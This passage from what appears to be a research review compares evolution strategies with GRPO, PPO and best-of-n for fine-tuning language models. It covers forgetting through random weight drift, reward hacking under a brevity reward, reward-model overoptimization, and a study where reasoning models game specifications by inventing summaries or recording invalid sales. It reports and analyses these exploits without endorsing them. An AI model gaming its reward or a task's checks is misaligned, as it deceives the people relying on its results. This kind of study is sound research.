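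This finding complicates Qiu and colleagues' argument that ES is less likely to settle on a solution that hacks the reward, because ES improves a whole cloud of models and such a solution rarely has good neighbours. These runs produced parents that were better than all their sampled neighbours, and the parents became more sensitive to noise as training went on. If noise lowers accuracy by about the same amount everywhere, as on the parabola in the first section, averaging over the cloud does not steer ES away from any particular solution. ES would avoid solutions that hack the reward only if noise damaged them more than solutions that don't, and nobody has measured this for language models.

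### Noisy and right-or-wrong rewards

Greedy decoding makes a model's score repeatable, but the score still doesn't change smoothly with the parameters. A tiny parameter change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and each answer may count only as 1 or 0. Dailey and colleagues found that accuracy jumped up and down over distances in parameter space much shorter than the noise vectors, and they treat these jumps as measurement error.

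Larger batches of problems reduce the error in a model's score. If a tenth of the answers in a batch are effectively coin tosses, the standard error of the score is about 2.2 points with 50 problems and 0.6 points with 800. If the altered models really differ by about one point, the differences between their scores on the small batch are mostly due to chance.

Normalization can make this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences between rewards to the same size as large ones. The length of an update therefore hardly depends on the rewards, which determine only its direction. If the rewards differ only by luck, ES takes a step of full length in a random direction. If the differences are partly real, the expected progress shrinks by the factor

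(real spread) / √((real spread)² + (error)²).

With a real spread of one point, this factor is about 0.41 for the batch of 50 problems and 0.87 for the batch of 800. In this simplified model, a larger population reduces the random movement in each update but does not change the factor.

Adding more noise to the parameters can help because it makes the real differences between models larger. But if the noise scale σ is too large, the curvature of the score obscures which directions are good. For a quadratic score, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the best σ grows with the square root of the measurement error, so it doubles when the error quadruples. On Sudoku, σ = 0.001 led to much more progress than 0.00025 or 0.0001, even though more of the altered models beat the parent at the smaller values.

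GRPO has a different weakness with right-or-wrong rewards. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, none is above average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. ES loses its signal only if all the altered models get the same total reward over the whole batch.

### Breadth of reasoning

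Coverage is the share of problems a model can solve at all, which accuracy on a single attempt doesn't measure. Researchers often measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose model A always solves 40% of the problems, model B has a 30% chance per attempt on 80% of them, and neither ever solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, A solves 40% and B solves 24% on average. With ten attempts, A still solves 40%, while B solves about 78%.

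Sarkar and colleagues say that GRPO is known to have difficulty improving pass@k, and report that EGGROLL can train for it directly. ES needs only one score for each altered model, and that score can be pass@k. In two other 2026 papers, Yunpeng Ba and colleagues claim that ES broadens coverage compared with GRPO, and Conor Hayes and colleagues also claim that ES broadens coverage. Hayes is also an author of the original language-model study. Such claims should be judged at several values of k, because the ranking of the methods may change between one attempt and ten.

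### Forgetting after the new task is learned

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. To measure it, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the Countdown puzzle and tested it during training on HellaSwag, an unrelated benchmark.

With ES, accuracy on Countdown was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable throughout.

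After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed most of them.

The title's "catastrophic" is a strong word for a 10% loss on one benchmark, and the forgetting result comes from one small model trained on one task. But the decline after 200 updates is still a drawback, because the model was losing an old ability while gaining almost nothing.

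### Drift as a random walk

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Consider a parameter that has no effect on the reward. Its noise is unrelated to the normalized rewards, so each update moves it up or down at random. One update averages 30 such random contributions, which gives the movement a variance of α²/N, where N is the size of the population. The variances of successive updates add up. After T updates of a model with d parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is therefore

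α²Td/N.

The main experiment trained a model with about four billion parameters on four tasks in a row, using α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 ES updates per task. For 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of √7,500, or about 86.6. The measured distances match the formula almost exactly.

| After training on | ES updates so far | Predicted distance, ES | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
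|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction assumes that the reward has no effect on the distance, so nearly all the movement must be random. The model still learns because the tiny useful part of the movement consistently points in a helpful direction. GRPO gets its direction from backpropagation and hardly moves parameters that don't affect the task. The ratio between the two methods was about 100 here and 1,000 in the earlier study, so it evidently depends on the model and the settings.

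The random walk also explains why forgetting continued after the Countdown score had levelled off. Random movement continues after the model stops improving, and the expected distance grows by another 58% between 200 and 500 updates. Some parameters may matter for HellaSwag but have no effect on Countdown, so ES training on the Countdown score would not correct changes to them.

Damage depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights step by step in the directions found by GRPO and ES, and its general abilities declined faster per unit of distance in the GRPO direction. On tests unrelated to training, the ES direction was about as harmful as a random one. ES does more damage overall because it moves the weights much further. They also blended the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions and found no drop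 in accuracy between the two models.

### Whether shorter training prevents forgetting

In the same experiments, forgetting depended at least partly on the number of updates per task. With 300 updates, the ES model clearly got worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones. With 100, it was much more stable and still about as accurate as GRPO on most tasks.

Some forgetting remained even then. Over the four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, the ES model improved from 79.7% to 81.9% and the GRPO model fell to 78.4%. GRPO stayed close to the original model even though Hoy and colleagues had switched off its KL penalty, which discourages drift.

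Results on earlier tasks were mixed too. Over three runs, the ES model's average Countdown score fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% at the end, with large differences between runs. GRPO's average rose slightly. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, the ES model's Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

KL divergence measures changes in a model's outputs instead of its weights, and ES and GRPO differ less on this measure. After training on Countdown alone, the ES model's outputs on Countdown had changed less than the GRPO model's (0.21 compared with 0.38), even though its weights had moved 87 times as far. Qiu and colleagues had also found low KL divergence for ES when they trained a model to give short answers. But ES's average change on tasks it wasn't currently training on was 53% as large as its change on the trained task, compared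 with 23% for GRPO. These percentages varied a lot across the three runs, especially for ES.

The random-walk formula suggests two other ways to halve the drift. One is to quadruple the population and keep the number of updates the same. The other is to use a quarter of the learning rate and four times as many updates, which would keep the total movement in the useful direction about the same. Either change would require about four times as much compute, and Hoy and colleagues did not test whether it prevents forgetting.

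Random drift during ES training could also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the model never exploits the reward, because that tendency does not affect its Countdown score. Qiu and colleagues expect models fine-tuned with ES to be less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, because they consider ES less prone to reward hacking, but the forgetting results are a reason to doubt this. HellaSwag, MMLU and IFEval do not measure refusals, so researchers would have to measure them separately before and after training with both methods.

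## Rewarding a language model for short answers: a test of reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues claim that fine-tuning a language model with evolution strategies (ES) is less prone to reward hacking than fine-tuning it with policy gradients. Their evidence is a single experiment in which they rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether the answers were right.

### A reward for brevity alone

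They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question they wrote the shortest correct answer, and the reward was

R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

with length counted in characters. For "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the shortest correct answer is "8", so an explanation of 101 characters gets −100. The answer "8" gets 0, the highest possible reward, but so do "7" and "#". The proxy objective is the right length, and the true objective is an answer that is both short and correct.

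Training used only two questions, this sum and one about whether penguins can fly. The test used eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with 20 sampled answers to each. Qiu and colleagues ran ES and GRPO four times per setting, for 1,000 updates each time. Both methods generated 30 answers per question at each update.

ES had no penalty for changing the model. GRPO had a KL penalty, equal to β times the KL divergence, which was subtracted from its training objective. Qiu and colleagues tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1.

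With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Higher values of β prevented this. Qiu and colleagues report no such answers from ES, although nothing in its reward discouraged them.

The table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85. Rewards are on a scale where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

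| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some cases |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some cases |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None reported |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None reported |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None reported |
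| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None reported |

(The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward.)

ES with the larger noise scale got the highest reward, and its outputs had changed about half as much as those of the best GRPO setting. ES was also much more consistent between runs. (As the Countdown experiments showed, ES can move the weights a long way while the KL divergence stays small.)

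Qiu and colleagues also tried lower learning rates for GRPO. At the two lowest, the model's rewards stayed close to the original model's. GRPO shortened the answers substantially only with a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty, and this combination often damaged the model.

### What the comparison leaves out

The averages exclude hacked models, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO models that did not hack the reward. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many of the four runs did. The exclusion may explain why GRPO seems to have moved further from the original model with a penalty of 0.0167 than with none. The difference may also be due to chance, since a spread of 0.811 over four runs gives a standard error of about 0.4.

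The comparison also has no separate measure of how many answers were correct. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a stand-in, because they say it correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions. They estimate it for each token as

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned one. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives its first token a probability of 0.9. If the original model gave that token 0.3, the estimate is 0.43. If the token is a stray symbol to which the original model gave 0.001, the estimate is 5.8. KL divergence is therefore good at detecting nonsense, but it would miss a wrong answer that the original model already considered plausible. Grading the answers would have been a better test, and with eight questions there were only 160 per model.

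The test used one model, two training questions and a deliberately crude reward, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Several of the researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops the method. Cognizant (2026) wrote that success in a few controlled settings does not make a method a foundation for this kind of training. The expanded version of the paper added mathematics and puzzle tasks, but no second test of reward hacking.

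No independent team seems to have published a replication of this experiment. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues did not repeat it. The GRPO implementation, which affected the Countdown results, could also affect how often GRPO produces nonsense.

### Noise at every token

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it more chances to sample a token that hacks the reward.

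Suppose the original model answers a question with a single stray symbol once in 1,000 attempts. GRPO samples 60,000 answers during training (two questions, 30 answers each, 1,000 updates), so about 60 of them would be single symbols even if the probability of such answers never rose. When one appears in a group with 29 long answers of equal length, its normalized reward is about 5.4, while each long answer gets −0.19. The update then makes the symbol considerably more likely.

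ES uses greedy decoding during training, so a token with a probability of 0.1% never appears unless noise in the parameters makes it the most likely one. This makes accidental discovery less likely.

But random sampling also finds short correct answers. "8" gets the same reward as "#", and the original model is far more likely to produce it, so GRPO should usually reinforce "8" first. However, if a few unlucky samples or overly large updates push the model towards symbols, the reward does not push it back. That would fit the finding that GRPO broke the model mainly at high learning rates with a weak KL penalty. Testing ES with random sampling would show how much greedy decoding contributes, but Qiu and colleagues did not do this.

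Stray symbols also appear with other rewards. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained with their own grades of their stories as the reward began to insert non-English tokens into the stories. In one story, a string of punctuation marks appears in place of the length of time a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

### Narrow and broad exploits

The other explanation is that solutions that hack the reward rarely have high-scoring neighbours, which would lower their average score under ES. A simple calculation shows when this explanation would hold.

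Suppose there is only one parameter, and the score has bell-shaped peaks of the form h · exp(−x²/2w²), where h is the height and w is the width. Averaging over noise with scale σ lowers the top of a peak to

h · w / √(w² + σ²).

With σ = 0.5, a peak for the intended solution and two possible exploits come out as follows:

| Peak | Height | Width | Height after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
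| Narrow exploit | 3 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| Broad exploit | 3 | 1 | 2.68 |

Both exploits score higher than the intended solution without smoothing. Smoothing lowers the narrow exploit's score below that of the intended solution, but the broad exploit still scores three times as much as the intended solution. ES therefore screens out only exploits narrower than about 0.16.

Even the narrow exploit can mislead ES. Smoothing lowers its peak but widens it from 0.1 to 0.51. One unit from the top, the original score is almost perfectly flat, while the smoothed score slopes clearly towards the exploit. If ES starts there and the intended solution is far away, it can climb an exploit that ordinary gradient ascent would not have found.

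In the brevity experiment, a symbol received the same reward as a correct answer of the same length, so the exploit did not receive a higher reward than the intended solution.

Smoothing would then help only if noise did more damage to models that produce nonsense, which isn't obvious. A model that gives the same symbol in answer to every question might tolerate noise better than one that has to work out each answer. A commenter on the forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which discusses the study, doubts that reward hacking is generally a more brittle strategy. The commenter suggests measuring how the reward changes around hacked solutions as the noise increases. For example, researchers could take hacked and unhacked models with the same reward, add noise with σ = 0.001 to both, and compare the losses.

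The humanoid experiments showed that ES can find robust walkers, but they didn't show that exploits are fragile, so they don't answer this question. Robustness would also preserve an exploit once a model has learned it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that gradient-free training can make a model's safety training more resistant to tampering with its parameters. If the model had instead learned an exploit from a flawed reward, the same resistance could make the exploit harder to remove.

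### What changes in many dimensions

With more parameters, smoothing lowers a peak once for every direction in which the score is sensitive. If a peak is equally wide in d directions, its smoothed height is

h · (w / √(w² + σ²))^d.

Small differences in width then matter more than large differences in height. With σ = 0.5 and 48 directions, an exploit three times as high as the intended solution but 10% narrower ends up slightly lower after smoothing. The same effect can favour an exploit. If both peaks have the same height and the exploit's is 10% wider, the exploit's smoothed peak is more than twice as high.

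Noise at σ = 0.001 moves a seven-billion-parameter model about 84 units in total, but typically only 0.001 units along any one direction chosen in advance. Smoothing can therefore remove an exploit only if the exploit is extremely narrow in some directions, or if small losses add up over a great many directions. Noise along a direction that damages the exploit and the intended solution equally doesn't favour either one. Nobody knows how many directions in a real language model damage one more than the other, so the two-peak example can't predict which solutions ES will favour.

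### Gradient-free training on learned reward models

Developers can't write a formula for helpfulness as they can for length, so they usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. These scores are a proxy too, and their errors are harder to foresee. Several teams have trained language models on such scores with evolutionary or other gradient-free methods.

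*When Evolution Strategy Meets Language Models Tuning* compares the reward model's score for each generated sentence with the average score. Qiu and colleagues classify this method as a search over outputs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test noise in the parameters.

Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, reduce the problem to a size that CMA-ES can handle:

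1. Add a pair of small matrices to each attention matrix of the model, a common method called LoRA, and train them on example answers.
2. Split each small matrix into fixed directions and a few numbers, called singular values, that set the strength of each direction.
3. Use CMA-ES to adjust only the singular values.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, this leaves about 1,800 numbers. The method matched or beat GRPO with LoRA on two sets of preference data, each with its own learned reward model. But a reward model's scores can rise because the answers are better or because they better exploit the reward model's errors, and finding out which requires judging the answers separately.

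ESSA would still be a good setup for a fair test of reward hacking, because Korotyshova and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same singular values from the same starting point. On competition mathematics, ESSA reached 72.3% and GRPO at most 51.0%. A test could use both methods to train against a flawed reward model, with human graders or a stronger model judging the answers.

Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, propose ZOPrO, which, like MeZO, uses mirrored pairs. It draws its noise partly from the direction the language model moved in the previous round and partly at random, excluding the direction the reward model last moved. The previous direction's share of the noise shrinks from 1 to 0 during each round. Between rounds, the reward model trains on new pairs of answers from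 the current language model.

ZOPrO consistently raised the reward on summarization, translation and conversation, though it fell short of some leading methods. Updating the reward model also defends against reward hacking, because it corrects scores for the kinds of answers the language model now gives. If ZOPrO hacked less, the absence of backpropagation would therefore not be the only possible reason. When Galatolo and colleagues tried PPO, a gradient-based method, in the same study, the model easily collapsed into producing only the marker that ends an answer.

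### Remedies that keep backpropagation

Adding a KL penalty to GRPO prevented nonsense answers in the brevity experiment, so avoiding them did not require switching to ES. But the penalty's weight, β, is hard to choose. Qiu and colleagues expect the best value to differ between tasks and to require an extensive search, and a penalty that is too strong stops the model from learning.

Another approach is to change the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training on a reward model alone steadily raised the scores it gave for counselling and creative writing, but quality on separate benchmarks eventually fell. With penalties that changed during training, quality kept improving for much longer and ended higher than the best level reached with the reward model alone.

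Gradient-based methods can also favour broad solutions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive a connection between how flat a solution is and how accurate the reward model is there. They penalise large gradients to steer training towards flatter regions. With this penalty, a GPT model preferred the trained model's answers more often, and the trained model did not hack an automatic judge of mathematics answers. These results support the idea that broad solutions help.

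Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that flatness was not enough. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. Their own remedy restricts the directions in which the model can change:

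1. Train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Find the K output directions that account for most of the change.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions, with more weight on the stronger ones.

The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole, at its peak and after one and two passes through the training problems. Sharpness-aware minimization is the flatness-seeking method from the section on simulated robots.

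| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both methods that seek flat regions delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A loophole in the prompts may be a broad exploit, which smoothing would not remove. If so, ES might learn it too, but Deng and colleagues did not test ES. All the runs also had a small KL penalty, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

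Projection did much better, but the table may make it look better than it is. With K at 5 or 10, the model avoided the loophole for only about 200 updates, and two passes through the problems probably take about 190. After 400 updates with K = 1, the proxy had not reached the level typical of hacking. The method also needs clean examples to find its trusted directions. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

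### Specification gaming after training for reasoning

Reward hacking in training can also affect what a model does later. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested finished models for specification gaming, which means taking unintended actions that score well on the stated measure. In one of its eight settings, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring code checks only the format. The model games the specification if it invents a summary for the missing article. In another setting, a model acting as a salesperson can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

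To see how reinforcement learning affects gaming, they compared four models before and after training for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training uses coding problems.

The increase may not all reflect a greater tendency to cheat. Some models had trouble with the more complicated tasks before this training, so they never got far enough to exploit them. The models in one of the four pairs also differed by an additional kind of preference training. The study did not compare reinforcement learning with ES, so it doesn't show whether ES would have raised the rate less on the same problems.

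Every model tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed the specification more often overall at the higher level, though the difference was small for some models and its direction varied between settings. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on a task, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

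## The same flawed scorer under different optimizers

The brevity experiment gave ES and GRPO the same flawed reward, but it used only one model and two training questions. Other researchers have also held a scorer fixed and changed the optimizer, comparing evolution with gradient ascent on images, and reinforcement learning with picking the best of several finished answers. Neither comparison includes ES, so they can't settle whether ES hacks rewards less. They do show whether exploiting a scorer requires backpropagation, and how hard it is to separate the effect of an optimizer from the effect of optimizing more.

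### Images that fool a classifier

An image classifier gives a picture a probability, or confidence, for each class it was trained on. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a classifier would label with the highest possible confidence. For example, the proxy objective could be the classifier's confidence that a picture showed a starfish, while the true objective was a picture that people would recognize as a starfish.

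The main scorer was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Nguyen and colleagues produced pictures for it in three ways:

- **Evolving pixels.** Each picture is a list of almost 200,000 separate numbers, and mutations change some of them at random.
- **Evolving patterns.** A small network takes in the position of a pixel and puts out its colour. Mutations change this network, which tends to draw symmetrical or repeating shapes.
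- **Gradient ascent.** The program backpropagates from the confidence to the pixels and changes all of them in the direction that raises it.

Both kinds of evolution used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, to keep the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. A mutated picture replaced the current one in any class where it scored higher.

| Method | Confidence | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
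| Evolving pixels | Median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations | Like television static |
| Evolving patterns | Median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations | Regular patterns with some features of the class |
| Gradient ascent | Continued until it reached 99.99% | Mostly unrecognizable, with blurry features of the class |

People would not have recognized most of these pictures. One evolved "baseball" was red stitching on a white background, features that distinguish baseballs from other classes but don't depict a ball. People had previously used the same kind of pattern network to evolve recognizable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so such pictures were possible.

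Evolution found the classifier's flaws without access to its gradients. The same evolutionary algorithm reached four times the median confidence in a quarter of the generations when it represented pictures as patterns instead of pixels. On a simpler classifier for handwritten digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

The table doesn't show that gradient ascent is more prone to exploiting flaws, because the two methods ran under different conditions. Gradient ascent ran until it reached a preset confidence, while evolution ran for a preset number of generations, with no common budget. They also started from different pictures. Adding a penalty to gradient ascent made its pictures more recognizable and slightly lowered the confidence, so its results depended on more than the use of gradients.

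Different networks shared many of the flaws. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. About 64% of the pictures evolved for one got the same label from the other, though only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. When the researchers averaged the scores of three networks with different designs, evolution still found pictures with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations.

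Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with the evolved pictures as an extra class. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained classifier put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of pattern network into the extra class. It had evidently learned to detect the style of pictures that such networks produce, which may not help against gradient ascent. The digit classifier could still be fooled after 15 rounds of retraining.

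Their main explanation is that a classifier only has to separate its classes from one another. The region it assigns to starfish can therefore extend far beyond anything that looks like a starfish, and its confidence can be very high deep inside that region. Any optimizer that gets there will produce a meaningless picture with a high score.

### One reward model, two optimizers

For language models, the closest comparison is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper compares two ways of optimizing against the same reward models: PPO, a policy-gradient method, and best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-n needs no gradients, but it isn't a form of ES because it never changes the language model's parameters.

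Measuring the true objective would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compares pairs of answers and marks the better one. Its score is the true objective.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict these choices. Their scores are the proxies.
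3. PPO or best-of-n raises the score of one proxy.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

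Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formulas that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the optimizer and the reward model. In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β the loss that eventually outweighs it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gold score would return to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples.

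Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

The difference between the formulas may not reveal much about the optimizers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

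Larger reward models and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model therefore did not overoptimize more, unlike larger networks in some of the environments that Pan and colleagues tested. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

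### What KL divergence measures

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

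log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.

Gao and colleagues treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Even if drawing more samples makes the better answer certain, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as is common with long answers.

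Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. That finding still holds after this correction, and the true difference is, if anything, larger. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the already changed model, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

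Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also differ in which exploits they can reach. Suppose the answer with the highest proxy score is an exploit that the original model produces once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 1.6% for 16 samples and 63% for 1,000. Best-of-n can never make an answer more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because an answer that has become slightly more likely appears more often in the next round of samples, where it can be reinforced again.

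Two methods with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much they exploit a flaw. For example, if the original model produces an exploit with a probability of one in a million, best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of 3 with about 54 samples and returns the exploit about 0.005% of the time. A model whose parameters had changed in just the right way could produce it 26% of the time with the same divergence. But training can also change a model's outputs in ways that affect neither score, which increases the KL divergence without exploiting any flaw.

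Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimized. The warning also applies to the brevity experiment, where Qiu and colleagues used KL divergence to compare ES with GRPO. ES's lower divergence shows that its outputs changed less on average, but not that it exploited the reward less.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar argument about training, selecting among samples and revising prompts. A method that can move further from the original model may reach larger scoring errors, but it may also move in directions where the scorer is accurate. A method that can't move as far can still do badly if an exploit is close to the starting point. Which method is most vulnerable therefore depends on where the errors are. Wahi supports this with mathematics and a small numerical illustration, not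 new experiments on language models.

### Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores

The proxy score is a fairer measure of how far optimization has gone, because PPO and best-of-n both optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. The gold score eventually fell with both methods.

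This is good evidence that overoptimization doesn't require backpropagation through the language model. It is weaker evidence about how much the choice of optimizer matters, because Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and other settings might have given different curves. The gold model is also a neural network similar to the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice.

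Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with PPO. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. In the brevity experiment, a KL penalty kept GRPO from producing nonsense, but this too might be because it reduced optimization rather than improved it.

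### Reward hacking without training

Best-of-n runs while the model is in use, so it can exploit a reward model even if nobody has trained the language model on that reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates, and more samples make this more likely.

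For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its position u in the proxy's ranking, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The table shows what best-of-n would return on average.

| Samples | Position in the proxy's ranking | True quality | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

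Four samples are best here. With 64, the top 5% almost always includes at least one of the samples, and best-of-n picks it.

Khalaf and colleagues show that with a flawed scorer, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. But under their assumptions, best-of-n can have at most one turning point. This makes the best number of samples easy to find if you can measure the true reward on some examples. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this for best-of-n and two variants. Soft best-of-n chooses among the samples at random, favouring higher scores, so it relies less on small differences in score. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and returns the best one.

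Best-of-Poisson is useful for understanding what the optimizer contributes. Suppose the aim is to maximize the proxy reward r minus a KL penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(λr(y)),

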